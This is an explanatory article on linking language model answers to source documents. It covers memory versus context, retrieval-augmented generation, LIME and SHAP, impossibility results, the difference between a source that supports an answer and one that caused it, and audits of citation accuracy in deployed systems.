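# Explaining a language model's answers by linking them to source documents

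## How a language model arrives at an answer, and what "source" can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text, including answers to questions, after training on a very large collection of documents. Source attribution links an answer, or part of it, to one or more documents. These may be web pages that a search program has just found, files that the user supplied, or items from the training collection. Most of the research is recent. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) found 134 relevant papers in a February 2025 search, 96 of them from 2024.

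People want these links for different reasons. Readers want to check facts. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, cite the case of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for its chatbot's false statement about bereavement fares. A link to the airline's written policy, or the lack of one, would have helped the customer check the statement. Developers want to find the training documents behind wrong or toxic answers. Authors whose work was used for training want credit or payment. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that these uses set different standards. One or two good sources may satisfy a reader, but a payment scheme that overlooks a major contributor could face a lawsuit. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability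 of Large Language Models*, add regulators to the list of interested groups and trace the idea of a legal "right to explanation" to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

Worledge and colleagues use the example of the question "What is the diameter of the Moon?" and the answer "3,475 kilometers". Suppose that a system is given two passages, A and B, when it answers this question, and that both contain the figure, as do many pages in its training data. Anyone can check that the answer is right, but saying where it came from is much harder because of how models produce text.

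### Tokens, weights and training

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number assigned to it. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The system picks a probable token, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. For a question and its surrounding text *x*, and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

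$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here *x* is the context, all the text available to the model when it answers, and *θ* is the weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Apart from chance in how tokens are picked, only these two determine the answer. A document can therefore affect the answer only by being in the context or by having changed the weights.

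The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* explains the training step with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The weights start as random numbers. The training program has the model predict each token of the sentence from the ones before it, compares the predictions with Jane Austen's words, and adjusts the weights slightly so that "people" becomes more likely after "There are few". It then adjusts the same weights using other texts, including a Lemony Snicket line that begins "There are few sights".

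In the simplest training scheme, the weights after *T* such steps are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

where *θ*₀ is the random starting point, *η* is a small step size, and *g*ₜ is the gradient for the batch of documents at step *t*: the direction in which a change of weights would most increase the prediction error on that batch. The finished model contains the total and none of the separate terms, much as a bank balance contains no list of deposits. The terms also depend on one another, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment. A page with the Moon's diameter can change the weights a good deal early in training and hardly at all later on, when the model already predicts "3,475" with confidence.

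A model's weights contain no pointer from a fact back to a document. Brink and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that "no single parameter encodes a fact" and that recall arises from patterns spread across the network. Users can see the effect when they ask a model without a search tool for references. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that models can answer correctly and still invent the citation, and it quotes studies from 2023 and 2024 that found invented references at rates of 86% and up to 91.4%. Those rates come from older models and are weak evidence about current ones, but the underlying difficulty remains.

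Developers can try to train a model to cite the documents it learned from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, attached an identifier to each document during further training and then taught the model to cite the identifiers, with good results on synthetic data. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia pages, web text and scientific papers, with models of 3 and 7 billion weights. They found that placing a document's title at its end helped little when a question paraphrased the document or combined several facts from it. Generating extra training text that restated each fact in varied forms and tied it to the title raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points. Their system also permits only titles that exist in the collection.

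Even this does not record where the answer came from. Huang and colleagues count a citation as correct if the named document supports the claim or matches the reference document for that question. A model could therefore pass by naming a suitable page about the Moon, even if the figure in its answer came more from a hundred other pages.

### Two routes to a fact

Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its trained weights without being shown a document. A model can also take a fact from its context, which is the text that the user or a search program has supplied. Researchers can most easily tell which source a model used by making the two disagree. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. The answer "Warsaw" indicates that the model used memory, and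 "London" indicates that it used the context.

Across six types of fact, the memorised answer appeared at a mean rate of 0.24, and larger models gave it more often. The rate was low partly because the smaller models could not say who wrote a book even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no memorised answer to give. All but the smallest models recalled capitals and official languages well, so these facts were a better test of memory against the prompt, and the results were unstable. Replacing the one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the context's answer more likely on every model. Rewording the question alone changed the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points on one model, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives a maximum of 80). It therefore makes little sense to describe a given model as one that answers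 from documents or one that answers from memory.

*Task Matters* (2025) reports that models still drew on parametric memory when told to rely on the supplied text, and still drew on the text when told to ignore it. Brink and colleagues cite work in which signals from memory and from context passed through largely separate parts of the network at the same time, and neither directly suppressed the other. Some answers may therefore not be attributable to memory or context alone.

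The source of an answer is easier to identify when the passages and the training pages conflict. In the Moon example, though, they agree, so the answer is "3,475 kilometers" whichever route produced it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) built a set of such cases in *Context or Knowledge*. When asked for France's capital, a model answers "Paris" both when the accompanying document names Paris and when the document is about Canada. When they asked the model for the source of its answer, it gave "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

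The two runs differed in the model's internal state. While processing text, a model stores intermediate numbers for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues waited until the model had answered, then replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same words but a different document. In every eligible case, the reported source switched to match the other run. Removing or replacing the document at that stage never changed the report. The researchers tested four models of 7 to 32 billion weights on one-sentence documents, and excluded runs that did not begin with the expected answer and report. They do not claim that a model's statements about its sources are reliable in general.

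Brink and colleagues reached a compatible result by another method. They prepared prompts for which the model could get a name either only from memory or only from the prompt. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers distinguished the two cases with a macro-F1 score (an average over both classes) of up to 0.96 out of 1, while classifiers given only the wording of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67. The internal numbers of models of this size (7 to 8 billion weights) evidently differ depending on where the name came from. But the training examples deliberately excluded cases where the model could use either source, as when passages A and B are in the prompt and the diameter is also in memory. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) also points out that an internal signal can predict which source the model uses, and researchers can even use it to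 change the answer, without it being what the unaltered model relies on.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most systems that show sources to users put documents into the context. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers with passages that a search step has fetched. With citations added, it runs in four steps:

1. A search program takes the question and returns the passages that match it best, here A and B.
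2. The system inserts the passages into the prompt next to the question, usually with an instruction to base the answer on them.
3. The model generates the answer token by token, using the longer context and the same weights as before.
4. The system marks citations, attaching a pointer to A, to B or to both.

Worledge and colleagues describe ALCE, a test set-up for answers with citations, which follows this pattern. It fetches 100 passages, keeps the few most relevant, and puts those in the prompt with an instruction to cite the ones used.

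Schreieder and colleagues stress that standard RAG stops after the third step, and that developers must add a mechanism for references. In set-ups like ALCE, the model writes the citation markers as it answers. It predicts them the same way it predicts the figure "3,475", and nothing in that process checks them against what happened inside the network. Other systems generate the answer first and then search for matching documents. A passage found that way may be excellent evidence, but it could not have influenced the answer through the prompt, because it was not in the prompt. Of the 126 approaches using external documents in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 58% retrieve before generating, 18% retrieve afterwards, 4% retrieve during generation, and 20% use documents that the user provides.

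Brink and colleagues observe that placing a passage in the prompt also does not guarantee that the model uses it. Suppose the system prints "3,475 kilometers" with a marker pointing to passage A. The model may have copied the figure from A. It may instead have copied it from passage B or produced it from memory, then attached the marker because A contains the same number. A mixture of these is also possible, and the user sees the same text in each case.

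### Three kinds of link

Worledge and colleagues offer a general form for all such links. Take a stretch of the answer together with its question, *z*; a pool of candidate documents, *D*; a rule *v* that scores how well a document *s* qualifies as a source; and a cut-off *α*. The links are then the pairs that reach the cut-off:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(z,s) \mid z \in Z,\ s \in D,\ v(z,s) \ge \alpha\}$$

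where *Z* is the set of all the stretches that need a source. The formula is useful mainly because it forces two questions on anyone who presents a link: which documents were candidates, and what did the score measure? Existing methods give three broad kinds of link.

One is a citation that the model writes, such as the marker pointing to passage A. Readers see this kind most often. It usually appears directly after the claim, as it does in 62% of the surveyed studies, and typically has no score.

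Another is a score for a passage in the prompt. A researcher or a monitoring tool runs a separate procedure to estimate how much the answer depended on A and how much on B. The scores can contradict the marker, for example when B scores high but the citation names A.

The remaining kind links the answer to a training document, through either a match or a score. To find a match, a tool searches the training data for the phrase "3,475 kilometers" or for pages with the same content. A score estimates how the model's output would have differed if a given page had carried less weight in training or been left out. For a fact as common as the Moon's diameter, a search may return thousands of pages, and removing any single one might change nothing. Both methods need access to the training data, which many developers do not release.

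These links concern different relations between a document and an answer. A document supports an answer if the document alone backs the claim, and it contributed to the answer if it helped cause the model to produce it. Researchers who study explanation make a related distinction between faithful explanations, which accurately describe what produced the output, and plausible ones, which convince a reader whether or not they are faithful. If the model produced the Moon's diameter from memory, the marker on passage A still directs the reader to good evidence, but it is a plausible and wrong account of where the figure came from.

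## Local and global explanations

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers one output for one input, and global if it covers how a model behaves or computes across many inputs. The citation attached to "3,475 kilometers" is local because it concerns one answer. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator reviewing it, wants a global explanation that covers questions nobody has asked yet. People easily confuse the two because they often base global claims on a handful of local ones. For instance, a user checks five well-cited answers and concludes that the chatbot relies on its documents.

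### The formal definition, and where RAG fits

Atakishiyev and colleagues give local explanation a formal definition. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the prompt and *f*(*x*) for the output. A local explanation is a simpler function *g* whose outputs are close to those of *f* for inputs in a neighbourhood *N*ₓ around *x*. The method chooses *g* from a family *G* of simple functions by solving

$$\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g; N_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

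Here *L* measures how much *g* differs from *f* within the neighbourhood, *Ω* measures how complex *g* is, and *λ* sets the penalty for complexity.

The value of a local explanation depends heavily on the size of its neighbourhood. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around *x* paired with a simple function *g* meant to match the model there, and considers two extremes. If the region contains only *x*, a constant equal to *f*(*x*) fits perfectly but adds nothing to the output. If the region contains every possible input, *g* has to replace the whole model. A useful explanation lies between these extremes, but researchers have rarely measured how large their explanations' regions are. Small regions also make explanations hard to check. An auditor who sees only outputs and explanations at sampled points needs several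 points in the same region to test *g*, and with many input features that can take a very large number of queries.

The survey by Atakishiyev and colleagues lists RAG as a type of local explanation, along with explanations the model writes in words, step-by-step reasoning, and scores for parts of the input. RAG does not meet the survey's own formal definition, because it builds no *g*. In the Moon example, it adds passages A and B to the prompt and runs the same model *f* on the longer *x*. This does not predict what the model would answer if A were missing or gave another figure. RAG is local only in the looser sense that it supplies material about an individual answer. A reader can use that material to check the diameter, but it does not describe the model's behaviour, even for this one prompt.

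### LIME

The survey's formula follows the one behind LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. To explain the classification of a text, LIME takes these steps:

1. It represents the text as a row of ones and zeros that record which words are present.
2. It makes many altered copies by deleting words at random.
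3. It runs the model on each copy and records the output, for example the probability of a class.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original text and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood. Copies close to the original count most.
5. It fits a linear function to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of words.

The coefficient of a word in that linear function estimates how much the word's presence raises or lowers the output for texts similar to this one. LIME doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it has to run the model many times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under 3 seconds on a laptop with 5,000 altered copies, while one prediction of an image network took around 10 minutes. They also warn that a linear function may fit badly if the model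 is highly non-linear even close to *x*. A user can estimate how badly the function fits on the altered copies, and should see that estimate along with the explanation.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output, and divides it among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

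Let *v*(*S*) be the output to expect when only the features in the set *S* are known. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages the changes over every possible order. For feature *i* among *d* features the result is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

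Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that the film review "not bad" is positive. The expected output is 0.5 when neither word is known, 0.4 when only "not" is known, 0.1 when only "bad" is known, and 0.7 when both are known. Adding "bad" first lowers the output by 0.4, and adding it after "not" raises it by 0.3, so its score is the average, −0.05. The same calculation for "not" gives changes of −0.1 and +0.6, and a score of 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.5 and 0.7. Anyone who saw only the score of −0.05 would think that "bad" hardly mattered, although it has a large effect in either order.

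Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley rule has these three properties: the scores and the starting value add up to the output, an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because *d* features have 2*ᵈ* subsets, so practical versions approximate them. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a linear function as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the fit recovers the Shapley values.

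Those properties do not define what it means for a feature to be absent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to choices like this. One version of SHAP replaces absent features with values drawn at random from the data, and another draws only values that tend to occur with the known features. The two versions agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

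### Global explanations

One way to get a global explanation is to average local scores over many inputs. Another is to take an inventory of the model's parts. Atakishiyev and colleagues define this inventory as a mapping from the model's weights and internal states to a description of what its components do. The components may be single neurons, attention heads (which move information between tokens), or circuits (connected groups of components that carry out a particular task). One well-known circuit continues patterns that have already appeared in the text.

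The function *f*(*x*) = *x*² shows what averaging can lose. Its slope is 2*x*, which is 6 at *x* = 3 and −6 at *x* = −3. The local explanation at 3 is the line 9 + 6(*x* − 3), which is accurate nearby. At 3.1 it gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At −3 it gives −27, but the true value is 9. The local explanation at −3 is a different line, 9 − 6(*x* + 3), which falls as *x* rises.

Averaged over the range from −3 to 3, the slope is

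$$\frac{1}{6}\int_{-3}^{3} 2x\,dx = 0$$

Both local statements are true where they were made, but the effects they describe cancel out in the average. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that *x* has no effect, although the output depends only on *x*. The same mistake can occur with language models. An old encyclopedia entry in the prompt might make correct answers more likely on history questions and less likely on current events, with an average effect near zero over a mixed set of questions.

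### From many local explanations to a global one

The usual remedy is to drop the signs before averaging. For *x*², the average size of the slope over the same range is 3, which shows that *x* matters but not in which direction. Scientists commonly do this with SHAP, averaging the absolute scores over a dataset and discarding the features with averages near zero.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can affect a model's output even when its average SHAP score is exactly zero. In their example, the data points lie on a ring in two dimensions. The output clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP score is zero at every point on the ring. The commonly used version of SHAP combines the first feature of one data point with the second feature of another, so it also evaluates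 the model at points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs at those points so that the effects cancelled.

They constructed the example deliberately, so it isn't evidence that such cancellation is common. They also found that shuffling each column separately before computing the scores fixes the problem for tables of data. The scores then cover the artificial combinations too, and a small average does imply that dropping the feature changes the predictions little. It is hard to see how this would work for prompts, since shuffling words between documents would mostly produce gibberish.

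Ribeiro and colleagues instead had people read a small set of explanations, chosen to be representative and to overlap little. They noted that local accuracy does not guarantee global accuracy, because a feature can matter in one place but not overall, or the reverse. Their best-known example suggests using local explanations to spot possible problems and counts over the whole dataset to check whether those problems are general. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either topic. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

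In *From large language models to small logic programs* (2024), Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested aggregation on language models that classify text. They applied seven local methods to nine datasets and combined each method's word scores over many texts. They reasoned that methods may differ on a single sentence but should converge over a large sample, because all of them describe the same model. Most of the combined scores were only loosely correlated. They conclude that when explanations conflict in this way, at least one must be unreliable.

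One procedure builds global explanations from local scores. It takes the words that a local method ranks highest, records which of them occur in each text, and fits a decision tree to the language model's predictions. The tree is then converted into a short list of rules, which closely matched the model's predictions on many of the datasets tested. This is sounder than plain averaging, since anyone can compare the rules with the model's outputs on new texts. However, a close match shows only that the rules predict the model's classifications, not that the model computes them that way. The method has also so far been used only to explain text classification, a much narrower task than writing answers.

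### Sorting the hard cases

Atakishiyev and colleagues treat "global" and "mechanistic" as near synonyms, where "mechanistic" means concerned with a model's internal workings. It is clearer to separate how many outputs an explanation covers from whether it uses the model's internals.

| Explanation | Outputs covered | Uses internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Citation on the Moon answer | That answer | No |
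| LIME scores for the Moon answer | That answer and close variants of the prompt | No |
| Influence score of a training page for one question | That answer | Usually |
| Influence summed over a thousand questions | Those thousand answers, taken together | Usually |
| Circuit found on one prompt template | Prompts built on that template | Yes |
| Rate at which a model prefers memory to context | The kinds of prompt tested | No |

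Both local and global explanations can be based on a model's internals or only on its outputs. An attribution graph, which maps the internal steps behind a single output, is local and based on internals. A feature dictionary, which catalogues patterns in a model's internal numbers, is also based on internals but is global. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a fluent false passage sways models more than a one-line false statement. That finding is global too, and they established it using only the models' outputs.

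Atakishiyev and colleagues report that an earlier survey classifies the influence of training data as global explanation, but a score for one page's effect on the Moon answer alone is local. Summing a page's scores over a thousand questions gives a global measure for that set, with the same weakness as the averaged slope. A page that helped with 500 answers and hurt the other 500 equally would have a total near zero, and a page with a large total may have had no effect on the Moon answer.

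Circuits are harder to classify as local or global. Researchers often find one by running many prompts with the same wording and different names or numbers, so the result covers more than a single output. They need a separate test to find out whether the model uses the same components when the wording changes. There is some encouraging evidence from closely related tasks. A 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, listed by Atakishiyev and colleagues, found that the openly available models GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B use shared parts of circuits to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. This supports a claim about continuing sequences, but not yet one about the model as a whole.

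### From one answer to the next, and back

A global explanation does not show why a model gave a particular answer. Someone who knows how often models relied on memory in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues would still have to examine an individual run to learn why it produced the answer "London". A list of a model's components has the same limit, because a model may contain a circuit for copying from the prompt but not use it for a given question.

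A local explanation is not enough to predict how the model will answer the next question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what is already known about it, and keep those that give the observed output at the input *x*. From these, they keep only the functions that would also have produced the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this final set is less complex than the previous one, by a standard measure of how flexibly a set of functions can fit random data.

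Several popular explanation methods are uninformative when little is known about the model. The slope at a point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as limits on how steep and curved the function can be for the slope, or on the depth of the tree for SHAP.

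The *x*² example shows how such an assumption narrows the possible values. If someone knows only that *f*(3) = 9 and that the slope there is 6, the value at 3.5 could be anything. If they also know that the slope never changes by more than 2 per unit of *x*, the value at 3.5 must lie between 11.75 and 12.25. At *x* = −3, the value could still be anywhere from −63 to 9, so even a strong assumption helps little far from the point explained. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such limits, or attest that an explanation holds throughout a stated region. Their proofs concern tabular data, and a comparable limit for a language model's response to a reworded question would be much harder to state.

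### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that shows a problem even with predictions for inputs close to the one explained. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference data. With a linear method, if the model adds up separate functions of separate features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

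With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, which is *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f* over the reference data. For *f*(*x*) = *x*² and reference data spread evenly from −3 to 3, the average is 3, so the score is 6 at both *x* = 3 and *x* = −3, even though a small increase in *x* raises the output at 3 and lowers it at −3. The slope at *x* = 3 is also 6, but this is a coincidence. If the reference data are spread evenly from −6 to 6, the average becomes 12 and both scores become −3, although the function and the points are the same.

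Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. Suppose that a user wants to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near *x*, for example whether raising a feature would increase the output, and uses the feature's score as evidence. The theorem assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, one in which behaviour near *x* does not fix behaviour far away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. In the worst case over such models, any rule for reading the scores then obeys

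$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of reporting that it is absent when it is absent. The sensitivity and specificity of a coin toss add up to 1.

The one-feature case shows why. Two models can have the same output at *x* even though one rises near *x* and the other falls. We can make their averages match by changing each model only at points far from *x*. Their scores are then identical, so no rule based on the scores can tell the models apart. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

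Under the theorem, SHAP fails because it satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The theorem shows that these methods can do no better than guessing for some models in a rich class, but they may do better on a particular trained model. It does not cover methods that fail to meet both conditions, and the plain slope correctly describes the effect of very small changes. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME in its original form does not guarantee completeness, so the theorem does not show whether it is reliable. The experiments used tabular and image data, so they do not measure how often the problem arises when a language model writes an answer.

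Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than many elaborate attribution methods. To test whether the Moon answer would follow a change in passage A, for example, one can edit the figure in A and ask the question again.

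## A source that supports an answer and a source that caused it

Editing the figure in passage A and asking the question again tests whether A influenced the Moon answer. Readers who follow a citation instead open A and look for the diameter. Either check can succeed when the other fails, but researchers have used "attribution" for both. Worledge and colleagues trace this to two fields. In language processing, attribution usually means finding a document that supports an output, which they call corroborative attribution. In explainability research, it means finding training documents that strongly influenced the output, which they call contributive attribution. In plainer words, these are support and contribution.

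### The two relations in symbols

Worledge and colleagues give a general formula for links that covers both relations. It links a stretch of the answer (the unit *z*) to each document *s* in the pool (the domain *D*) whose score under a rule (the evaluator *v*) reaches the cut-off *α*.

Suppose "3,475 kilometers" is the only unit, passages A and B are the domain, and the evaluator gives 1 to a document that supports the claim and 0 to any other. With a cut-off of 1, the set contains two links, one to A and one to B. If the evaluator instead measures influence on the model, the same question, answer and passages may produce one link or none.

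Worledge and colleagues write the two kinds of evaluator as

$$v_{\text{corr}}(z,s) \in \{0,1\} \qquad\qquad v^{M}_{\text{cont}}(z,s) \in [0,1]$$

The superscript *M* stands for the model. It appears only in the contribution score, because anyone can judge support from the answer and the document alone.

Evaluators differ in how strictly they define support. Suppose an answer gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. An exact-match evaluator requires the words "3,475 kilometers" to appear in the document, so a page with "3,475 km" fails. A paraphrase evaluator accepts that page. An entailment evaluator accepts any document that implies the claim, including a page that gives the Moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometers.

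To test whether a document contributed to an answer, one compares the model with a copy trained without that document. One version of the test measures how much the error on the original answer changes. Another considers what the copy would answer. The page contributed if the copy would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", which loses the exact figure, but not if it would answer "3,475,000 meters", which makes the same claim. Worledge and colleagues apply this test only to training documents, but it also works for a passage in the prompt if one removes the passage and runs the same model again.

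An older test by Rashkin and colleagues, on which Worledge and colleagues build, checks only whether a document supports an answer. A judge first checks that the output makes a statement that is clear on its own, then asks whether "According to *P*, *s*" is true, where *P* is the document and *s* is the statement. For the Moon, the sentence is "According to passage A, the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers". The test doesn't involve the model or check whether the statement itself is true, so a page that wrongly gives the diameter as 5,000 kilometers fully supports an answer with that figure.

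### Four cases

Since support and contribution are separate relations, a cited passage can stand in any of four positions.

| | Passage A contributed | Passage A did not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A supports the answer** | The model copies "3,475 kilometers" from A. | The model produces the figure from memory, and A contains it too. |
| **A does not support the answer** | A gives the Moon's circumference, 10,921 kilometers, and the model presents it as the diameter. | A is about tides, and the model produces "3,475 kilometers" from memory. |

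A reader who opens a cited source can tell whether it supports the answer, but not whether it caused the answer. This matters most when the model misread the source. Citing the misread passage provides no evidence for the answer, but it explains the answer better than citing a supporting page the model didn't use, because it shows where the mistake came from, which a developer trying to fix the system would want to see.

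A passage can also affect an answer without supporting it or causing an error. An article on lunar missions that uses metric units but never gives the Moon's diameter might be why the answer is in kilometers and not miles. Worledge and colleagues note a similar problem with training documents, where methods that estimate influence may flag documents irrelevant to the answer's content.

With real answers, it is often impossible to tell which column applies. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. The model may have produced the advice from memory or garbled something on one of the pages, and reading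 the pages can't show which.

### From "supports" to "explains"

A cited page that supports an answer explains that answer only if several other things are also true.

The cited page must first support the answer. This is the easy part to check, although audits of real products find many cited pages that don't support the answer.

A page can have caused an answer only if the model had access to it, either in its context or during training. Systems that write the answer first and then search for matching documents can cite pages the model never saw. Checking whether the page supports the answer won't catch this error, because a page published next week could support today's answer just as well.

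The model must also have used the page. This is the weakest step, because the figure could have come from passage B or from memory. Researchers call a citation post-rationalized if the cited passage did not produce the answer. Worledge and colleagues observe that if another model gave the same output, the same documents would support it, so support cannot establish which source a model used. If one model copies the diameter from A and another recites it from memory, the same pages support both answers. A list of those pages cannot explain either answer, because an explanation would have to show whether the model copied the diameter or recalled it.

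Even if the model did copy the figure from A, the citation shows only where the figure came from. It doesn't explain why the model used A rather than B, or what computation copied the figure into the answer.

A source's support for an answer is evidence, though not proof, that the source caused it. The evidence is stronger when the model would have been less likely to give that answer without the source. Suppose a model is asked for the Moon's diameter in kilometres, and answers "3,475" 99% of the time with passage A in the prompt and 98% of the time without it. The answer is then almost no evidence that A mattered. Now suppose A contains a misprint, "3,457", and the model gives that answer 90% of the time with A and 1% of the time without it. The misprinted answer is 90 times as likely with A, so it is strong evidence that A influenced the model. Support is also strong evidence when the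 answer is last night's football score or an obscure clause in a user's own contract, because the model would be unlikely to produce either without a source. Most of what people look up falls somewhere between these cases and the Moon's diameter.

### How people and classifiers score support

Judges have to know what the claim is before they can apply the test of Rashkin and colleagues. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about labelling genetically modified food, with the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". A judge must replace "They" with "Consumers" before checking this claim. Sentences also often contain several facts. In the same example, one source supports half of a sentence and another source supports the other half, so a reader interested in a single fact has to read the whole sentence and both sources.

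Human judges are slow and expensive, so most large evaluations use an entailment classifier, a model that takes a document and a claim and predicts whether the claim follows from the document. In *Document Attribution*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary language model for this, with a one-line instruction to answer only yes or no to whether the reference entails the claim. Their example of entailment is that "It is raining outside" entails "The ground is wet". A strict judge might reject this, since the ground under a bridge stays dry. Worledge and colleagues point out that entailment in ordinary language is always approximate, and that people and classifiers may rely on different background knowledge when judging it.

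Rawte and colleagues tested their approach on AttributionBench, a collection of claims paired with references. Their best model had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 73.8 out of 100 on four of the question sets, but only 55 on ExpertQA, a set curated by experts. The models were old, and newer classifiers do better in some of the audits below. Still, the variation suggests that a classifier validated on easy questions may do poorly on hard ones.

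Once each sentence and citation has a verdict, two numbers summarise the answer. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose that a longer answer about the Moon has four sentences and five citations:

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers. | A supports it, C does not | Yes |
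| That is about a quarter of Earth's diameter. | B supports it | Yes |
| Its average distance from Earth is 384,400 kilometers. | A supports it | Yes |
| Its diameter grows by 3.8 centimeters a year. | D does not support it | No |

Passage D gives 3.8 centimeters as the yearly increase in the Moon's distance from Earth, not in its diameter. The scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\% \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

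Precision and recall are both necessary, because if the system deleted every citation except the one to B, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 25%. An answer that only pasted in the passages would score 100% on both, even if it helped the reader very little. Neither number would change if the model had ignored all four passages when it wrote the answer.

The terms vary between papers. Worledge and colleagues call the first measure "coverage" and use "attribution recall" for a much more demanding one, the share of all qualifying documents that a system finds for one claim. Thousands of pages qualify for a claim about the Moon's diameter, so an answer with two perfect citations would score close to zero. That low score would matter to someone using contribution scores to pay authors, but not to readers.

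### Citations in deployed systems

In 2023, Liu and colleagues had people score the citation recall and precision of generative search engines. Those products have since changed too much for the results to apply to current ones, but later audits measure similar things, usually with a classifier replacing most of the human judges.

A source link must at least work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work, depending on the system. For 3% to 13%, the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, also had no copy, which suggests that the page never existed. These rates are approximate because a real page that the archive had missed would also count as invented.

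Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented addresses at a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the search-assisted models. But the rate was 13.3% for the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 3.5% for OpenAI's, so the comparison is weak evidence about research agents as a class. The problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%.

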